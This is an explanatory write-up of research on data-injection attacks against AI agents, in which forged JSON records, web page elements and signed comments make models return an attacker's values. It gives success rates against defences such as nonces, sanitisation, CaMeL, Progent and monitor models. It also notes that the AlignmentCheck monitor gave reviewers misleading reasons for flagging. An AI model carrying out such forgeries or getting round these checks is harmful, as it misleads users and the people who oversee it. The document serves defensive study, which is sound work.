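Choi and colleagues built 157 test cases to measure how often models misread forged data. In 112 of them, the model answers a question about a JSON record, such as who wrote the first comment on an issue, what a file's ID is, or how many events a calendar contains. In the other 45, the model has to give the number of an element on a web page. Most of the JSON came from real GitHub and Google services. An attack counts as successful if the model returns the attacker's value.

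Without an attack, the models answered 81.2% to 84.8% of the JSON questions and at least 97.8% of the web page questions correctly. The attack success rates, with and without nonces, were:

| Model | JSON, no defence | JSON, nonces | JSON, attacker guesses the nonce | Web page, no defence | Web page, nonces | Web page, attacker guesses the nonce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
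| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% | 0% | 73.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 3.0% | 1.5% | 60.0% | 0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 0% | 3.0% | 33.3% | 0% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 0% | 3.0% | 93.3% | 0% | 100% |

Every model was vulnerable. The attack success rates for JSON are close together, while those for web pages range from a third to 100%. All the web page rates in the table are multiples of one fifteenth, so they may come from as few as 15 attacks per model, and the ranking of the models on web pages is not very reliable. All six models now have successors.

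### Nonces and sanitisation

The idea for the nonces came from a failed attack on OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas. Atlas gives page elements random identifiers instead of numbering them in order, so the attacker couldn't predict the "Buy Now" button's identifier. Choi and colleagues also used random identifiers in their web page tests.

For JSON, they added a random six-character suffix to each field name, so "name" might become "name_f7x9k2". They told the model to trust only fields with the right suffix. If the characters are lowercase letters and digits, as in this example, there are about 2.2 billion possible suffixes.

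Nonces usually had little effect on utility. On web pages, the models answered as many ordinary questions correctly as they did without nonces. On JSON, utility stayed within one percentage point for four models, but fell from 81.2% to 74.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 83.9% to 78.6% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

On web pages, guessing the identifier correctly restored the attack completely, and on four models the attack worked better than with no defence. Perhaps a random-looking identifier makes a forged button more convincing. On JSON, a correct guess hardly helped the attacker, so the models' protection there can't have come from keeping the identifier secret. The instruction about suffixes may have made them read the field names more carefully. If so, an attacker who tailored the forgery to that instruction might do better than these tests suggest.

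With page elements, the software also enforces the nonce. If the model tries to click an identifier that isn't in the map, nothing happens, regardless of how the model interpreted the page. No program makes that check when a model reads a suffix on a field name.

Nonces also need a name or identifier to attach to. JSON fields and numbered page elements have one, but an issue written in plain text or Markdown (a simple formatting language) does not.

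Sanitisation, the other defence Choi and colleagues tested, removes quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields before the model reads them. The sanitiser has to remove a wide range of characters because so many can pass for delimiters.

Removing these characters lowered the attack success rate to at most 3.0% on JSON and 26.7% on web pages. But utility fell to between 67.9% and 72.3% on JSON and to between 67.2% and 80.6% on web pages, because links and file paths contain the same characters. The damage would probably be worse for a coding agent, since removing brackets and quotation marks from a fix would break it.

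### Tests on a whole agent

For the tests on an agent, Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and AgentDojo's simulated workplaces, and changed the tool results to JSON. They wrote 108 data injection attacks and compared them with 935 of the benchmark's instruction injections. Without any added defence, instruction injection succeeded 0.2% of the time and data injection 49.1% of the time. With defences, instruction injection stayed between 0.0% and 0.7%, but data injection varied a lot:

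| Added defence | How it works | Data injection success |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | A classifier checks what the model reads | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | A second model checks the agent's actions against the request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | The agent plans its steps before reading data | 40.7% |
| Nonces | Random suffixes on field names | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policies | A quarantined model reads the data | 25.0% |
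| CaMeL Normal | The same, with labels and policies | 23.1% |
| Progent | Rules restrict each tool call | 22.2% |
| CaMeL Strict | Labels also cover influence through branches | 0% |

Llama Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections but none of the 108 data injections, which contain nothing that looks like an order. AlignmentCheck allowed 94 of the 108 and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the false data as the reason in only one of those 14. In the other 13, it gave unrelated reasons that would have misled the reviewer about where to look.

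The contrast between 0.2% and 49.1% somewhat exaggerates the difference between the two kinds of attack. The instruction injections are a fixed, published set, so the developers of GPT-5.2 could have trained against attacks like them, while the data injections were new. Instruction injections written for this model would make a fairer comparison and would probably succeed more than 0.2% of the time. The gap is still a serious warning about agents whose developers rely on a good AgentDojo score.

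Choi and colleagues suggest extending the training so that models also learn to distinguish trusted fields from untrusted ones, and training classifiers on forged records and tool results, but they tested neither idea. Trained models have done badly against adaptive instruction injections, so there is little reason to expect a guarantee from this approach.

### What the nonces miss

With nonces, the agent completed almost as many tasks as before (83.3% compared with 86.5%), but more than a quarter of the attacks still succeeded. Each successful attack added a false entry to a list that the agent then processed as a whole.

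Suppose a user asks for the total of her recent payments, and her bank's tool returns three, for 20, 30 and 50 dollars. An attacker made one of these payments and wrote its description to imitate a fourth payment of 900 dollars. The forged fields have no suffix or the wrong one. If she had asked who sent the first payment, the model would look for the field with the right suffix and ignore the forgery. But to work out a total, it adds up everything that looks like a payment and answers 1,000 dollars instead of 100.

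Ordinary code would add up the amounts correctly without a nonce, because a parser finds three records in the tool's result. An agent that can run code could leave the arithmetic to a program, provided it reads the original result and not a copy the model has typed out.

### A missing label in CaMeL

CaMeL's three versions show how much its protection depends on labels. Without policies, a forged record can make the quarantined model extract the wrong value, which then goes into the next tool call. Labels and policies should catch this error.

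In CaMeL's normal mode, the policies stopped almost no attacks. With them, 25 out of 108 attacks succeeded, compared with 27 without them. Choi and colleagues traced this to a bug, which they reported to CaMeL's developers. When the quarantined model extracted a value from a tool result, the software didn't copy the result's label to the new value. In the bug-fix example, the command taken from the GitHub thread would lack the label showing that anyone could have influenced it, so a policy that blocks commands from strangers wouldn't block it.

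CaMeL Strict stopped all 108 attacks, but the agent completed only 36.5% of its ordinary tasks. Narisetty and colleagues cite 77% for CaMeL in a different set-up. Strict mode attaches more labels, and Choi and colleagues also extended the policies to cover the agent's final answer to the user. That answer often has to repeat what an outsider wrote, so this extension may account for much of the difference.

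Progent's utility was 81.4%, close to the undefended agent's, and it let through fewer attacks than nonces did. Progent can block a forged value only when a rule restricts that argument. For instance, if the user asks the agent to pay whoever sent an invoice, a rule written in advance can't specify the right account.

### A signed comment that imitates another

None of these tests involved digital signatures, so what follows is an inference from how signatures work and from Choi and colleagues' results.

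Suppose GitHub required every author to sign their comments, and the agent software checked each signature. The attacker, eve456, writes the same comment as before and signs it with her own key. The signature is valid because she wrote the comment, nobody has changed it since, and the author field correctly names her. But the body still imitates the end of her record and the start of one by alice, the maintainer, and the signature covers this imitation along with the rest of the body.

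What happens next depends on which part of the system decides whose comment it is. Let *a* be the author field of a comment, *h* the hash of its body and metadata, *s* its signature, *pk*(*a*) the public key on file for that author, and *M* the set of maintainers. Software that reads the author field itself can keep a comment only if

Verify(*pk*(*a*), *h*, *s*) = true and *a* ∈ *M*

The body affects this test only through its hash. Nothing eve456 types there can change *a*, and her name isn't in *M*, so the software drops her whole comment, including the part that claims to be by alice, before it reaches the model.

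Suppose the software only checks the signatures, adds the word "verified" to each valid comment, and gives the model the whole thread as text. Even if the software makes no mistake, a model that misreads the forged punctuation will read eve456's comment as two, and she can type "verified" in the second one herself. The model then attributes her command to a verified maintainer. Choi and colleagues' JSON attacks succeeded at least about a third of the time without such a mark, and nobody knows whether adding one would make them more or less successful.

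A "verified" mark on eve456's comment could make things worse. *WebMCP-Phalanx* (2026) tested a defence for browser agents that labelled tools as trusted when they registered. The labels barely affected attacks in content that the tools returned later, which didn't exist when the software assigned the labels. When the attack was in a tool's description, the labelled agent did slightly worse than the unlabelled one, because the malicious tool was labelled as trusted. The mark on eve456's comment would be accurate, unlike those labels, but the model could still wrongly conclude from it that the comment is trustworthy.

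*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and enforce security rules in software outside it. On that view, software outside the model must check the author field, so that a misreading by the model can't change the result.

Filtering by author can still let false data through. Maintainers often quote the comment they are replying to, and alice's signature would then cover eve456's words, including the forged record. Alice might even quote the command to warn people against it. The software would need to remove quotations first, or maintainers would need to put the recommended command in a separate field.

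An agent that also needs the rest of the discussion could read the whole thread, as long as the software checks the command before running it. The software would search the original records for the exact command and require it to appear in a comment signed by a maintainer. A command that appears only in eve456's comment would fail, even if the model attributed it to alice. The check would also reject a correct fix that the model had adapted to the developer's machine, and it could still accept a harmful command that a maintainer had quoted in a signed comment.

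When the check fails, the software can ask the developer for approval. If it does, it should take the author's name from the record it found, so that the approval message shows eve456 instead of the maintainer, to whom the model attributed the command.
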